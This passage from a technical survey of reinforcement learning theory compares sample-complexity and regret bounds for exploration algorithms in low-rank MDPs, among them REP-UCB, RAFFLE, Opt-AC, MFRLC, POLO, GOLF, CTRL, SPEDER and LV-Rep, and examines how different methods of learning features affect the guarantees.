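RAFFLE explores without a reward, just as FLAMBE does, yet its bound is smaller than REP-UCB's. So pursuing the reward can't account for most of REP-UCB's improvement over FLAMBE. RAFFLE and REP-UCB both replan after every round, and Cheng and colleagues give this as a main reason RAFFLE needs so much less data than FLAMBE.

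RAFFLE improves on REP-UCB by clipping its value estimates. When it plans, it computes

Q̂ₕ(s, a) = min{1, b̂ₕ(s, a) + Ê[V̂ₕ₊₁(s′)]},

so the estimated total of all future bonuses never exceeds 1. REP-UCB caps each bonus but not their sum, which can reach about 2H. Clipping the sum is safe because true values lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy in the learned model can then differ from its value in the real environment by at most 1, so an upper bound on the difference remains valid when capped at 1.

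With clipping, the proof multiplies the model error f by at most 1 instead of about 2H. This lowers the loss bound by a factor of H and the number of episodes required by a factor of H². In the example, the number of episodes falls by a factor of 100, but only relative to REP-UCB's simplified bound. In the unsimplified bracket, clipping reduces the second term from about 3,225 to 322 and leaves the first at 2,040, so the number of episodes falls by a factor of about five. Clipping helps most when the horizon is long compared with √(dA).

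Opt-AC saves a factor of d because it doesn't need the large regulariser that adds d²L to α² in REP-UCB and RAFFLE. That addition puts a d³L term in the upper bound on the sum of squared bonuses, which is α²d.

Huang and colleagues avoid this by bounding the model error directly on the sampled pairs, so their α² is only of order AL. They still have to compare sampled with average bonuses when they add up the losses, because the next policy will meet new states. But they make this comparison only once, after they have bounded the bonuses on the samples, and it adds d²L to the total. The sum of squared bonuses is then of order

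(Ad + d²)L instead of (Ad + d³)L.

With A = 4, d = 10 and L = 20, that is 2,800 instead of 20,800.

This improvement is not clear from the published bounds. Huang and colleagues write RAFFLE's bound as H⁵d⁴A²/ε² on their scale and report that Opt-AC improves on it by a factor of d. But Cheng and colleagues prove a bound for RAFFLE with A(A + d²) in place of A²d², which is smaller than Opt-AC's published bound whenever A is larger than about d + 1. With d = 10 and 100 actions, it is smaller by a factor of five.

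This doesn't mean that RAFFLE is better when there are many actions. Huang and colleagues also simplify at the end, replacing Ad + d² with Ad². If one keeps the two terms separate, their proof gives

H³d²A(A + d)/ε²

on the table's scale. This is never larger than RAFFLE's bound, and in the example it comes to 5.6 × 10⁸ episodes.

OLIVE, which uses no bonus, has a bound of H³d²A/ε², or 4 × 10⁷ episodes in the example. The remaining difference is a factor of A + d. By these bounds, an agent that avoids OLIVE's intractable search by planning with a bonus in a single model needs 14 times as much data in the example.

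### What the numbers mean in practice

Take REP-UCB's bound with d = 10, A = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and let ln(|M|/δ) be 20, which corresponds to about 24 million candidate models with δ = 0.05. Then

10⁴ × 4² × 20 × 10⁵ × 10² = 3.2 × 10¹³ steps.

A simulator that runs a million steps per second would need a year to collect this much data, and a robot that takes ten actions per second would need about 100,000 years. These figures assume the unspecified constant is 1 and omit the theorem's other logarithmic factors, which would multiply both times by about 40,000 if taken literally.

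This is an upper limit for every environment of rank 10 with four actions, including the worst one, not a forecast of training time. The proof uses a series of inequalities, each of which is loose in most environments. The total reward is at most 1, so no policy can lose more than 1, and the theorem guarantees no smaller loss until about 3 × 10¹¹ steps. Under this bound, an agent could perform well long before then or still perform badly.

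The theorem is more informative about how the data requirement grows. The number of states doesn't appear in the bound, so a higher-resolution camera doesn't in itself raise it. Doubling the number of candidate models raises the logarithmic term from 20 to only 20.7. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 4, doubling d by 16, and doubling the effective horizon by 32. These growth rates are also upper limits, so the data a real agent needs may grow more slowly.

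Polynomial growth in the horizon is the main achievement, as a comparison with purely random exploration shows. Suppose an agent takes uniformly random actions throughout every episode. In a given episode, its actions match those of a particular deterministic policy at every step with probability 1/A^H. By averaging the rewards from matching episodes with suitable weights, it can estimate the value of the best policy for every candidate model from about A^H/ε² episodes, again ignoring logarithms, and then pick the policy with the highest estimate. (This takes an enormous amount of computation, but here we are only counting data.)

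| Horizon | Random actions | REP-UCB | Opt-AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10⁹ |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 5.1 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 50 | 1.3 × 10³² | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2.0 × 10¹¹ |

When a task lasts ten steps, random actions have the best guarantee of the three. Opt-AC's published bound drops below the one for random actions at 13 steps, and REP-UCB's does at 20. By 50 steps, random exploration is impractical. These theorems therefore give no reason to prefer a learned bonus to random actions for a short task with few actions, although the bonus may still work better in practice.

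One might hope to escape the worst case with RAFFLE's stopping test, which ends exploration as soon as

2V̂ + 2√(AL/n) ≤ ε,

where V̂ is the largest total bonus that any policy can collect in the learned model. In an easy environment, this could happen well before the worst-case number of episodes.

With the values of α from the proof, however, the test takes a very long time to pass even under favorable conditions. Suppose H = 10, L = 20, all feature vectors have length 1, and the agent's data at every step are spread evenly over ten orthogonal feature directions. Every bonus is then about 46/√(n/10) after n rounds. The agent needs about 8 × 10⁸ rounds of ten episodes each, or 8 × 10⁹ episodes, before the ten bonuses of an episode add up to at most 0.05. RAFFLE's worst-case bound, with the same logarithm included, is only ten times larger. The second term of the test matters much less, since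 it falls below 0.1 after 32,000 rounds.

Most of the data requirement in this example comes from the size of α, which has to cover every model error that the proof doesn't rule out. If a practitioner chooses a much smaller α, the bonuses fall sooner, but the stopping test is no longer a guarantee.

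## Do the guarantees bound the reward lost while learning?

A sample-complexity bound does not measure the reward an agent loses while it learns. This is acceptable for an agent trained in a simulator, where a failed episode uses only computing time. But a robot that learns while delivering parcels in a real building will fail to deliver some of them, so its owner will want a bound on regret.

The analysis of REP-UCB comes close to providing one. Over N rounds, Uehara and colleagues bound the sum

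∑ₙ [V^π* − V^πₙ]

by a quantity of order √N, and the lemma even has the title "Regret". Just above it, however, they explain that it isn't a regret guarantee. The agent never follows πₙ through a whole episode, because every episode ends in random actions.

### Who pays for each episode

REP-UCB plays one episode per round, and the sum above adds up the reward the agent would have lost if it had followed πₙ throughout each episode. The reward lost through the two random actions doesn't appear anywhere.

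That loss need not shrink as the agent learns. Suppose a task requires ten correct actions in a row, with four actions to choose from at each step, and gives a reward of 1 at the end. With a horizon of ten, Opt-AC plays nine episodes per round, each with random actions at two consecutive steps. Even if it has found the right sequence and follows it at the other eight steps, an episode succeeds with probability 1/16. The agent loses about 8.4 in expected reward per round, or 8.4 million over a million rounds, even though the policies it computes lose nothing.

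Regret includes all of those 8.4 million. Deployment regret includes only the losses of the computed policies, so it is zero here. Sample complexity is nine million episodes, regardless of how much reward they earned.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues set out this accounting explicitly for MFRLC, their algorithm for problems with a constraint such as a safety requirement. In round k, the agent plays one full episode with its current policy πᵏ. For each step h, it also plays two auxiliary episodes in which it follows πᵏ⁻¹ to step h and takes a random action there. With H = 10, a round looks like this:

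| Episodes in one round | Number | Regret | Deployment regret | Sample complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| πᵏ from start to end | 1 | reward lost | reward lost | 1 episode |
| πᵏ⁻¹ up to step h, then a random action | 20 | reward lost | nothing | 20 episodes |

Over K rounds the agent plays K(2H + 1) episodes, and the theorem covers K of them. It bounds the deployment regret by order

H³d²A^(3/2)K^(3/4),

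divided by the margin by which some policy can satisfy the constraint. For a million rounds, K^(3/4) is about 32,000. The agent also plays 20 million auxiliary episodes in that time. If each of them lost only 0.01, they would lose 200,000 in total.

The same bound applies to the constraint violation, with the same omission. If the constraint is meant to keep the robot away from a staircase, the theorem doesn't limit how often a random action makes it fall down the stairs. Even over the K episodes that count, the theorem bounds only the net violation. Liu, Xiong and colleagues add up the shortfalls over all rounds before setting a negative total to zero, so a very safe policy in one round can offset a dangerous one in another.

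### Why K^(3/4) and not √K

The loss in a round is roughly proportional to the square root of the mean squared error of what the agent has learned. For REP-UCB, this error is of order 1/n after n rounds, so its square root is 1/√n, and

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N ≈ 2√N.

The guarantee for MFRLC's learned features is weaker. Their error falls only like 1/√k, so its square root falls like k^(−1/4), and these square roots add up to about (4/3)K^(3/4) over K rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the sum is about 1,330, compared with 200 under the stronger guarantee. To halve its average loss, an agent needs sixteen times as many rounds under the weaker guarantee and four times as many under the stronger one.

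The full proof gives the same exponents. It multiplies an elliptical norm of the true features φ*, which sums to order √(dK), by √(k · error). An error of order 1/k cancels the k, but an error of order 1/√k leaves √k under the root, which adds a factor of K^(1/4).

The slow rate comes from how MFRLC learns its features. It searches for a feature map that predicts a whole class of test functions well, rather than fitting a model by maximum likelihood, and stops as soon as the worst remaining error is below a threshold of order 1/√k. Liu, Xiong and colleagues attribute the K^(3/4) rate entirely to this step but don't prove that it is necessary. Algorithms for constrained problems achieve √K when they are given the features, but it is an open question whether any can do so without them.

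### Exploring first, then committing

Any sample-complexity bound yields a genuine regret bound if the agent does all its exploring at the beginning. Suppose an algorithm needs C/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of optimal, and the total reward of an episode is between 0 and 1. The agent runs the algorithm and then follows the resulting policy for the rest of its T episodes. It loses at most 1 per episode while exploring and at most ε per episode afterwards, so

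Regret(T) ≤ C/ε² + εT.

A smaller ε reduces the regret in the second phase but makes the first phase longer. The best choice is ε = (2C/T)^(1/3), which gives a regret of about 1.9 × C^(1/3)T^(2/3).

For example, let C = 1,000 and T = 10⁹. Then ε is about 0.013. The agent loses at most 6.3 million in reward over 6.3 million episodes of exploration and at most another 12.6 million in the remaining episodes, for a total of about 1.9 × 10⁷. This is 1.9% of what a perfect agent could collect if every episode offered a reward of 1. If random actions caused no losses, so that the sum in REP-UCB's lemma were the agent's actual regret, the bound would be about √(CT), or 10⁶, which is 19 times smaller.

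(The theorem can fail with probability δ, and the agent might then commit to a bad policy for a very long time. Setting δ = 1/T limits the expected cost of this to 1 and adds only a logarithmic factor to C.)

The theory gives a C much larger than 1,000. In Opt-AC's published bound, with H = 10, d = 10 and A = 4, C is 1.6 × 10⁷ before constants and logarithms. With T = 10⁹, the agent may lose up to 4.8 × 10⁸, nearly half of all the reward. For fewer than about 10⁸ episodes, the regret bound exceeds T, so it guarantees nothing.

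A sample complexity bound of C/εᵖ leads to regret of order T^(p/(p+1)), so FLAMBE, with p = 10, gets T^(10/11). MFRLC's average loss of K^(−1/4) corresponds to p = 4. If its agent explores first and then commits to a policy, its regret over all episodes, including auxiliary ones, is of order T^(4/5).

### Random actions in some of the episodes

An agent that doesn't know T in advance can spread out its exploration. In episode t, it runs a round of REP-UCB with probability proportional to t^(−1/3), and otherwise follows a policy drawn at random from those it has computed so far. By episode t it has explored in about t^(2/3) episodes, so its average loss when not exploring falls to order t^(−1/3). Over T episodes, the losses from exploring and from not exploring each add up to order T^(2/3), as before.

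*On Constant Regret for Low-Rank MDPs* (Sturm, 2024), a master's thesis, analyzes a similar variant of REP-UCB that also learns from the episodes without random actions. Its regret bound for general low-rank MDPs is of order H³d^(3/2)A·T^(3/4), which is worse in T although the agent uses more data. The likely reason is the importance weighting in the proof. REP-UCB's bound on the number of episodes contains a factor of A for each of the two random actions. If the agent acts at random in only a fraction ξ of its episodes, both factors become A/ξ. The regret from model errors and bonuses then grows from √T to √T/ξ, and the random actions add another ξT. These terms are equal at ξ = T^(−1/4), where each is T^(3/4).

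If an agent ignores the episodes without random actions, having fewer informative episodes raises its data requirement by a factor of only 1/ξ, instead of 1/ξ². Including the ignored episodes surely wouldn't make the agent worse, but the proof can't make use of them.

### Rewards that change between episodes

Committing to one policy makes sense only if the task stays the same. The parcel robot may have new destinations every day, and in the worst case an adversary chooses the reward function for each episode. The transition probabilities stay fixed, and regret is measured against the single policy that would have been best over all T episodes.

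Zhao and colleagues study this problem in *Learning Adversarial Low-rank Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition and Full-information Feedback*. "Full-information" means that the agent sees the whole reward function at the end of each episode, including the rewards of actions it didn't take. Their algorithm, POLO, changes its policy gradually so that one unusual episode can't undo everything it has learned. After each episode, it multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential function of the action's estimated value.

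POLO computes these values in a learned model with an elliptical bonus. The model has to stay fixed for several episodes because near-optimism holds only on average over starting states, so the proof compares policies inside the learned model. If the model changed after every episode, the target of the gradual updates would keep changing. POLO therefore refits its model only once every M episodes, then restarts its policy from uniformly random actions. In a fraction ξ of episodes, it takes two random actions at the end of the roll-in.

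Leaving out all other factors, this has three costs:

- ξT for the random actions
- T/√M for the restarts, since each block of M episodes costs about √M
- √(MT)/ξ for errors in a model that may be up to M episodes old

All three are equal when ξ = T^(−1/6) and M = T^(1/3), which makes the regret of order T^(5/6). Over a million episodes, this means acting at random in one episode in ten, refitting every 100 episodes, and incurring regret on the order of 100,000.

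In *Beating Adversarial Low-Rank MDPs with Unknown Transition and Bandit Feedback*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2024) reduce this to T^(2/3) by again separating learning the model from updating the policy. Their agent first runs RAFFLE for about T^(2/3) episodes to learn a model that works for any reward function the adversary may choose later. It then keeps the model fixed and updates only its policy, losing further reward of order √T. They argue that POLO does worse because it explores too little early on, so its policy updates rely on poor value estimates. Their full bound is of order H³(d² + A)T^(2/3).

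Liu, Wei and colleagues show that if the agent sees only the rewards it receives (bandit feedback) and rewards can be arbitrary, regret must grow with the number of states, which defeats the purpose of learning features. They therefore assume that rewards are linear in the true features. With this assumption they again achieve regret of order T^(2/3), but only with computationally intractable methods. Their practical alternatives, which need only a solver for certain optimization problems, have regret of order T^(4/5).

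None of these upper bounds matches the best lower bound. Zhao and colleagues prove that regret of order √(dAT), times a factor for the horizon, is unavoidable even when the reward never changes. In their construction, the agent must take one particular action to reach the right intermediate state and another to reach the only good final state. Finding the combination is as hard as finding the best of dA slot machines. Not knowing the features therefore makes regret grow with A, as it does sample complexity.

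### √T with Thompson sampling

Ren and colleagues prove regret of order √T for a version of their algorithm SPEDE, which applies to environments of the form s′ = f(s, a) + Gaussian noise and derives its features from an estimate of f. The agent uses Thompson sampling. It starts with a prior distribution over candidate functions f and updates it after every episode. Before the next episode, it draws one candidate at random from the updated distribution, plans as though this candidate were the truth, and follows the resulting policy to the end. It explores because the draws vary as long as it is uncertain. Since there are no auxiliary episodes or extra random actions, the bound covers everything the agent does:

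E[Regret(T)] of order √(H³T × ln N × D).

Here N is a covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every candidate closely, and D is the eluder dimension of the set of candidates.

To define the eluder dimension, take a list of state-action pairs x₁, …, xₙ and a further pair x. We call x ε-independent of the list if there are two candidates f and g with

∑ᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)‖² ≤ ε² and ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ > ε.

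Two such candidates agree closely on everything in the list but disagree about x, so data about the list can't determine what happens at x. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is ε′-independent of those before it, for some ε′ ≥ ε. It measures how many times in a row an agent can mispredict an outcome despite learning from all its earlier errors.

For functions that are linear in m known features, the eluder dimension is about m, up to a logarithmic factor. But it can be very large even when the logarithm of the number of candidate functions is small. Suppose there are a million state-action pairs, and the candidates are the zero function and, for each pair, a function that is 1 at that pair and 0 everywhere else. The logarithm of the number of candidates is about 14, but the eluder dimension is a million, because after any number of zeros the next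 pair could still be the one where the function is 1. REP-UCB's bound depends on the set of candidates only through the logarithm of its size, since the low rank of the environment limits how many surprises there can be.

The √T bound therefore depends on a strong assumption about f. Ren and colleagues intend their result for general function classes, including neural networks, but they assume that the eluder dimension is finite. They work out the bound in full only for functions that are linear in known features. In that case, the agent still has to learn the features of its linear MDP, but it builds them from other features it is given.

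The guarantee is also an average over environments drawn from the prior. If the true environment belongs to a group with a prior probability of 1%, the agent's average regret in that group could be 100 times the bound. The proof does not show that a learned bonus works. Ren and colleagues compare Thompson sampling with an optimistic algorithm, but they use that algorithm only for the analysis, and it searches for the most optimistic candidate consistent with the data instead of adding an elliptical bonus.

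### √T with a search over value functions

GOLF, an algorithm from *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, achieves √T without a prior. It works much like OLIVE, but it judges candidates by their squared Bellman errors on past data and follows the chosen candidate's greedy policy for a whole episode. In 2022, Xie and colleagues proved that the regret of GOLF is of order

H√(C T ln|F|),

up to further logarithms, if the environment has a property called coverability and the class F of candidates is complete.

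Coverability means that each step has one distribution ν over state-action pairs such that no policy visits any pair x with probability above Cν(x). The agent doesn't need to know ν. Completeness means that the Bellman update of any candidate is also a candidate.

Low-rank MDPs satisfy both conditions. For coverability, some d state-action pairs have true features that form a barycentric spanner, so the features of any other pair are a combination of theirs with coefficients between −1 and 1. By the argument used for SpanRL's cover, the next-state probabilities of any pair are then at most d times the average over these d pairs. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) calls this property pushforward coverability and lists low-rank MDPs among the environments that have it. Spreading the average evenly over all actions multiplies the bound by the usual factor of A, so C is at most dA, or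 40 for d = 10 and A = 4.

For completeness, let F contain every function of the form r(s, a) + φ(s, a)ᵀw, with φ from the class Φ and w from a suitable range. The Bellman update of any function in a low-rank MDP is the reward plus a linear function of φ*, and realizability puts φ* in Φ. The logarithm of the size of F is then about ln|Φ| + d, up to logarithmic factors, and the regret bound becomes

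H√(dA(ln|Φ| + d)T).

Apart from the horizon, this exceeds the lower bound by a factor of only √(ln|Φ| + d).

Coverability takes over the role of the elliptical potential lemma. Let pₖ(x) be the probability that the agent visits x at a given step in episode k. Then

∑ₖ ∑ₓ pₖ(x)² / (Cν(x) + ∑ᵢ₍ᵢ<ₖ₎ pᵢ(x)) ≤ 2C ln(1 + T).

This follows from replacing one of the two factors pₖ(x) by the larger number Cν(x). For each x, the sum of the remaining fractions over the episodes grows only logarithmically, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, and the numbers Cν(x) sum to C. The agent therefore can't keep visiting pairs that its earlier policies rarely reached. The argument uses no feature map, so it holds even though the agent's features change from one episode to the next.

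Each episode of GOLF requires the same kind of intractable search as OLIVE. *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (2026) describes work from 2025 that achieves a √T bound for low-rank MDPs with changing linear rewards, even with bandit feedback, but does not guarantee polynomial-time computation.

### Can a bonus with learned features reach √T?

For low-rank MDPs in general, the best proven regret bound for algorithms that explore with a bonus computed from learned features is of order T^(2/3). Nobody has proved a √T bound for such an algorithm.

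| Method | Rewards | Rate | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| REP-UCB, RAFFLE or Opt-AC, then commit | fixed | T^(2/3) | exploration comes first |
| Sturm's variant of REP-UCB | fixed | T^(3/4) | none beyond realizability |
| MFRLC | fixed, with a constraint | K^(3/4) | omits 2H of every 2H + 1 episodes |
| POLO | changing, fully visible | T^(5/6) | none beyond realizability |
| RAFFLE, then policy updates | changing, fully visible | T^(2/3) | exploration comes first |
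| SPEDE | fixed | √T | average over a prior, bounded eluder dimension |
| GOLF | fixed | √T | intractable search |

GOLF shows that the data contain enough information for regret of order √T, and no lower bound rules out an efficient algorithm with the same rate. But such an algorithm would have to explore differently, because an agent with regret of order √T can take random actions that lose substantial reward in only about √T episodes, or roughly 32,000 out of a billion. If it learned only from those episodes, with C = 1,000, its policy could still lose about 0.18 per episode, or 1.8 × 10⁸ in total, which is nine times the loss from exploring first and then committing. The agent would therefore have to learn mainly from episodes in which it follows its own policy, and those may contain no data about the actions that the policy avoids.

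Sturm gets close to √T under much stronger assumptions. He assumes that the best policy is unique, that every other action is worse than the best one by at least Δ, and that the best policy visits each state-action pair it can reach at a given step with probability at least p. He also assumes that the class of candidates contains features with certain convenient properties. After a warm-up period, the agent's computed policies are exactly optimal, and it loses reward only through its occasional random actions. If it takes them with probability t^(−q) in episode t, for some q below 1/2, its regret is of order T^(1−q).

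The warm-up gets longer as q approaches 1/2. With H = 10, d = 10 and A = 4, it lasts more than 10²² episodes for q = 0.25 and more than 10¹¹¹ for q = 0.45, even if all the other quantities in the bound equal 1.

An agent that knows Δ and p can stop exploring once it has identified the best policy, and its regret then stops growing. An ordinary sample-complexity bound leads to the same conclusion. A policy that deviates from the best one somewhere loses at least Δp, so a single deterministic policy that loses less must be optimal in every state it reaches. With Δ = 0.1, p = 0.01 and C = 1,000, finding one takes about a billion episodes. However, p is the probability of visiting one exact state. For the robot with the camera, each state is a single image, which may have almost no chance of appearing under the best policy. The number of episodes grows like 1/p², so this guarantee is weakest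 in environments where an agent needs to learn its features.

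## Which methods of learning the features keep the guarantee?

The theorems for REP-UCB, RAFFLE and Opt-AC all assume that the agent can fit its model exactly by maximum likelihood, which it can't do with a neural network and camera images. Practical algorithms therefore learn φ̂ in other ways but compute much the same bonus. The bonus keeps its guarantee only if the new method has the properties of maximum likelihood that the proof relies on.

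### What the proof needs

The guarantee depends mainly on a small model error. Over n sampled transitions, the squared errors f² must add up to at most about L on both data sets, D and D′, even though the agent chose its policies using earlier fits. If the sum grows faster, α has to grow with it, which is why MFRLC's deployment regret is of order K^(3/4) and not √K.

The features in the bonus must also belong to the model in which the agent plans, because the one-step-back inequality depends on replacing P̂(s′|x) with μ̂(s′)ᵀφ̂(x). Suppose the robot took its features from an image classifier and planned in a separate simulator. The classifier might give two doorways the same features although they lead to different rooms. Visits to the first doorway would lower the bonus at the second, while the simulator could remain wrong about the room behind the second. In a model of the form μ̂ᵀφ̂, doorways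 with the same features would also have the same predictions, so data from one would test the prediction for both.

The proof also requires the vector ∑ μ̂(s′)g(s′) to have length at most √d for every function g with values between −1 and 1. Without this limit on μ̂, a learner could shrink the bonuses simply by rescaling φ̂ and μ̂.

Finally, the predicted probabilities should be non-negative and sum to 1. The simulation lemma holds without this condition, but planning may fail. If γ = 0.99 and the probabilities sum to 1.02 at every state-action pair, the model multiplies future rewards by 1.0098 per step instead of 0.99, so the estimated values are infinite.

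### Why maximum likelihood is hard to run

The difficulty comes from the constraint

∑ μ(s′)ᵀφ(s, a) = 1 for every pair (s, a),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. It can't be left out, because doubling μ would then raise the log-likelihood by 0.69 per sample, and doubling it again would add another 0.69. But for greyscale images of 84 × 84 pixels with 256 shades, the number of terms in the sum has about 17,000 digits.

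An obvious remedy is to divide each prediction by its total, Z(s, a) = ∑ μ(s′)ᵀφ(s, a). This total equals φ(s, a)ᵀu, where u = ∑ μ(s′) is a single vector of d numbers that serves every state-action pair. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the same factorisation for a related model in their survey of these methods, *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning*. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning*, therefore overstate the computation needed when they object that the agent would have to estimate the total for many pairs whenever it chooses an action. The harder problem is computing u, which changes with every training step and requires a sum over all next states.

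The length limit on μ is just as awkward, since it concerns every bounded function g. Zhang and colleagues get around it by writing the model as

P(s′|s, a) = p(s′)μ(s′)ᵀφ(s, a),

where p is a fixed distribution that the agent can sample from. Jensen's inequality then bounds the squared length by the average of ‖μ(s′)‖² over samples from p. The agent can penalise this average during training, or cap the outputs of the last network layer.

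### Contrastive learning

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, CTRL, replaces density estimation with a recognition task. For each recorded transition, the agent draws m decoy states y₁, …, yₘ from p and trains the model to pick out the real next state. With score(s′) = μ(s′)ᵀφ(s, a), it maximises the sum of

ln [score(s′) / (score(s′) + ∑ⱼ score(yⱼ))].

If the real next state scores 6 and three decoys score 1, 2 and 1, the model assigns the real one a probability of 0.6. Doubling all four scores doesn't change that probability, so the agent doesn't need Z(s, a).

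As m grows, the average decoy score approaches Z(s, a), and the objective approaches ln(score(s′)/Z(s, a)) minus ln m. Apart from terms that don't depend on the model, this is the log-likelihood. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two estimators coincide in the limit and take the rest of the argument from Uehara and colleagues. The bonus, its cap of 2, the settings of α and λ, and the bound on the number of samples are the same as in REP-UCB.

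This theorem holds only as m goes to infinity. Zhang and colleagues describe the total variation error for a finite number of decoys as an open problem, although they mention concurrent work by Qiu and colleagues that bounds it for a different contrastive objective. Finite m matters most when the decoys are too easy to rule out. If only one decoy in a million is a plausible next state and each transition has 100 decoys, a plausible decoy appears about once in 10,000 transitions, so the task rarely tests whether the model can tell plausible next states apart.

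The bonus has a further weakness here, because the objective doesn't change if the learner multiplies φ(s, a) by a different positive number for each pair. Halving the features of a single unvisited pair, for example, halves that pair's bonus but leaves every recognition probability unchanged. Zhang and colleagues penalize the squared logarithm of the estimated Z(s, a), mainly as a numerical aid, but for an unrestricted network this penalty determines the scale of the bonus.

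CTRL's listed procedure also omits the second random action after each roll-in and the second data set, D′, that are used in the proof it borrows. The implementation differs further from the proof by mixing random actions with actions from the current policy.

### Spectral decomposition

Another way to avoid the constraint is to minimise a squared error instead of maximising a likelihood. SPEDER, from Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Decomposition Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, looks for the φ and μ that minimise

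E[∑ (P(s′|s, a) − μ(s′)ᵀφ(s, a))²].

Multiplying out the square gives a constant, minus 2E[μ(s′)ᵀφ(s, a)] over observed transitions, plus the average of ∑ (μ(s′)ᵀφ(s, a))². The agent can estimate the middle term from data without knowing P, and the last term stops μ from growing without limit. If two possible next states have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the minimum is at 0.7 and 0.3, even though the objective doesn't require the values to sum to 1. With shared features and limited data, however, some fitted values can be negative.

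The name comes from singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions ordered by size. This decomposition gives the best d-dimensional approximation, in squared error, of the matrix of transition probabilities. Ren and colleagues require the average of φφᵀ over the data to equal I/d so that the last term takes little computation.

If the covariance matrix uses the same data, that requirement makes it a multiple of I, so the elliptical bonus depends only on the length of φ̂(s, a). Suppose two pairs have separate features, and one was sampled 99 times and the other once. To meet the requirement, the first feature vector must have length 0.71 and the second 7.1. The rare pair then gets ten times the bonus, about the same ratio as a count-based bonus would give. But a length of 7.1 exceeds the theory's limit of 1, and if the learner also enforced that limit, no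 unvisited pair could get a larger bonus than the pairs in the data. In practice SPEDER imposes the requirement as a penalty, so this conflict is less severe.

Ren and colleagues prove that with n samples the expected squared error is at most of order ln(|F|/δ)/n, where |F| is the number of candidate models, even when the data are collected adaptively. The rate is right, but the proof for REP-UCB uses a different error, f. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be any of a million images, and the model spreads its probability evenly over a million others. Then f is 2, its largest possible value, while the sum of squared differences is only 2 × 10⁻⁶. If the logarithm is 20, the bound allows this model until the agent has ten million samples.

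To close this gap, Ren and colleagues assume that the features and rewards, squared and summed over the state space, total at most d. They also assume that the fitted model is a valid probability distribution, which the objective doesn't ensure. Under these assumptions, they bound the number of episodes by order d⁴A²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²). Their setting allows a reward of up to 1 at each step. If an episode's total reward is at most 1, the power of 1/(1 − γ) falls from six to four. REP-UCB's bound also has the fourth power when it counts episodes. Its published theorem has the fifth power because it counts environment steps.

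The assumption about features is much stronger than it looks. Since the probabilities sum to 1 and ∑ μ(s′) has length at most √d, every feature vector must have length at least 1/√d. If the states are discrete, each adds at least 1/d to the total, so there can be at most d² states. With d = 10 that is 100 states, few enough that an agent could count visits instead.

For continuous states, the limit applies to the volume of the state space, which depends on the units. A hall of 20 by 20 metres has a volume of 400 when measured in metres and 4 when measured in tens of metres. But the larger unit multiplies all probability densities by 100, so the constant in the error bound, which is proportional to the largest density, also grows by a factor of 100.

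Gao and colleagues present a version of the objective that avoids part of this problem. It divides each squared difference by the overall frequency P(s′) of the next state, which leads to the loss

E[(φ(s, a)ᵀν(s′₋))²] − 2E[φ(s, a)ᵀν(s′₊)],

where s′₊ is the observed next state, s′₋ is a state drawn at random from the agent's data, and P(s′)ν(s′) takes the place of μ(s′). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weighted error is never smaller than f², so the mistake with the million images would count as at least 4. Gao and colleagues don't prove how quickly this error falls with more data. The rate would presumably depend on how much likelier a next state can be after one particular pair than it is overall.

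### Latent variables and the kernel form of the bonus

A latent-variable model satisfies the probability constraint by construction. LV-Rep, from Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Variable Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, has one network that outputs a distribution p(z|s, a) over latent values and another that outputs p(s′|z). If both are standard distributions, such as Gaussians, their combination

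P(s′|s, a) = ∫ p(z|s, a)p(s′|z) dz

is automatically a probability distribution. The feature vector φ̂(s, a) is the whole function p(·|s, a), with one coordinate for each latent value.

The likelihood now contains an integral over z, which Ren and colleagues replace with a lower bound, the ELBO ("evidence lower bound"). A third network q guesses z after seeing the next state, and

ln P(s′|s, a) ≥ E_q[ln p(s′|z)] − KL(q(z|s, a, s′) ‖ p(z|s, a)),

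where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q departs from the prediction made beforehand. The two sides are equal when q is the exact posterior distribution of z.

For example, suppose the kitchen and the hall are equally likely beforehand, and the observed image has probability 0.08 in the kitchen and 0.02 in the hall. The image's true likelihood is then 0.05, and the posterior probability of the kitchen is 0.8. The bound is exact when q equals this posterior. If q instead gives each room a probability of 0.5, the bound corresponds to a likelihood of only 0.04. The learner would then choose a worse model with a likelihood of 0.045 if q matched that model's posterior exactly, and more data would not correct the choice.

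The theorem excludes this case by assuming that q can represent the posterior of every candidate model, so that maximising the ELBO is the same as maximising the likelihood. Gao and colleagues also describe a common variant that multiplies the KL term by a factor β. When β is not 1, maximising this modified objective is generally not the same as maximising the likelihood, even if q meets this assumption.

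With a continuous z, the covariance matrix has infinitely many rows. The agent can avoid it by working with similarities between pairs. Let κ(x, y) = φ̂(x)ᵀφ̂(y), let G be the matrix of similarities among the n sampled pairs, and let κ(x) be the vector of similarities between x and each of them. Then

φ̂(x)ᵀΣ̂⁻¹φ̂(x) = [κ(x, x) − κ(x)ᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹κ(x)] / λ.

With 99 samples at (1, 0) and λ = 1, the right side is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 for another pair at (1, 0), so the pair's norm is 0.1, as before. (Gao and colleagues' formula omits the inverse, which would make the bracket 1 − 9,900.) The time and memory needed now depend on the number of samples instead of the number of features. After a million samples, G has 10¹² entries.

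In LV-Rep's theory, similarity depends on a kernel k(z, z′), a function that measures how alike two latent values are. Its regulariser λT⁻¹, where T is the integral operator of the kernel, amounts to setting

κ(x, y) = E[k(z, z′)], with z drawn from p̂(·|x) and z′ from p̂(·|y).

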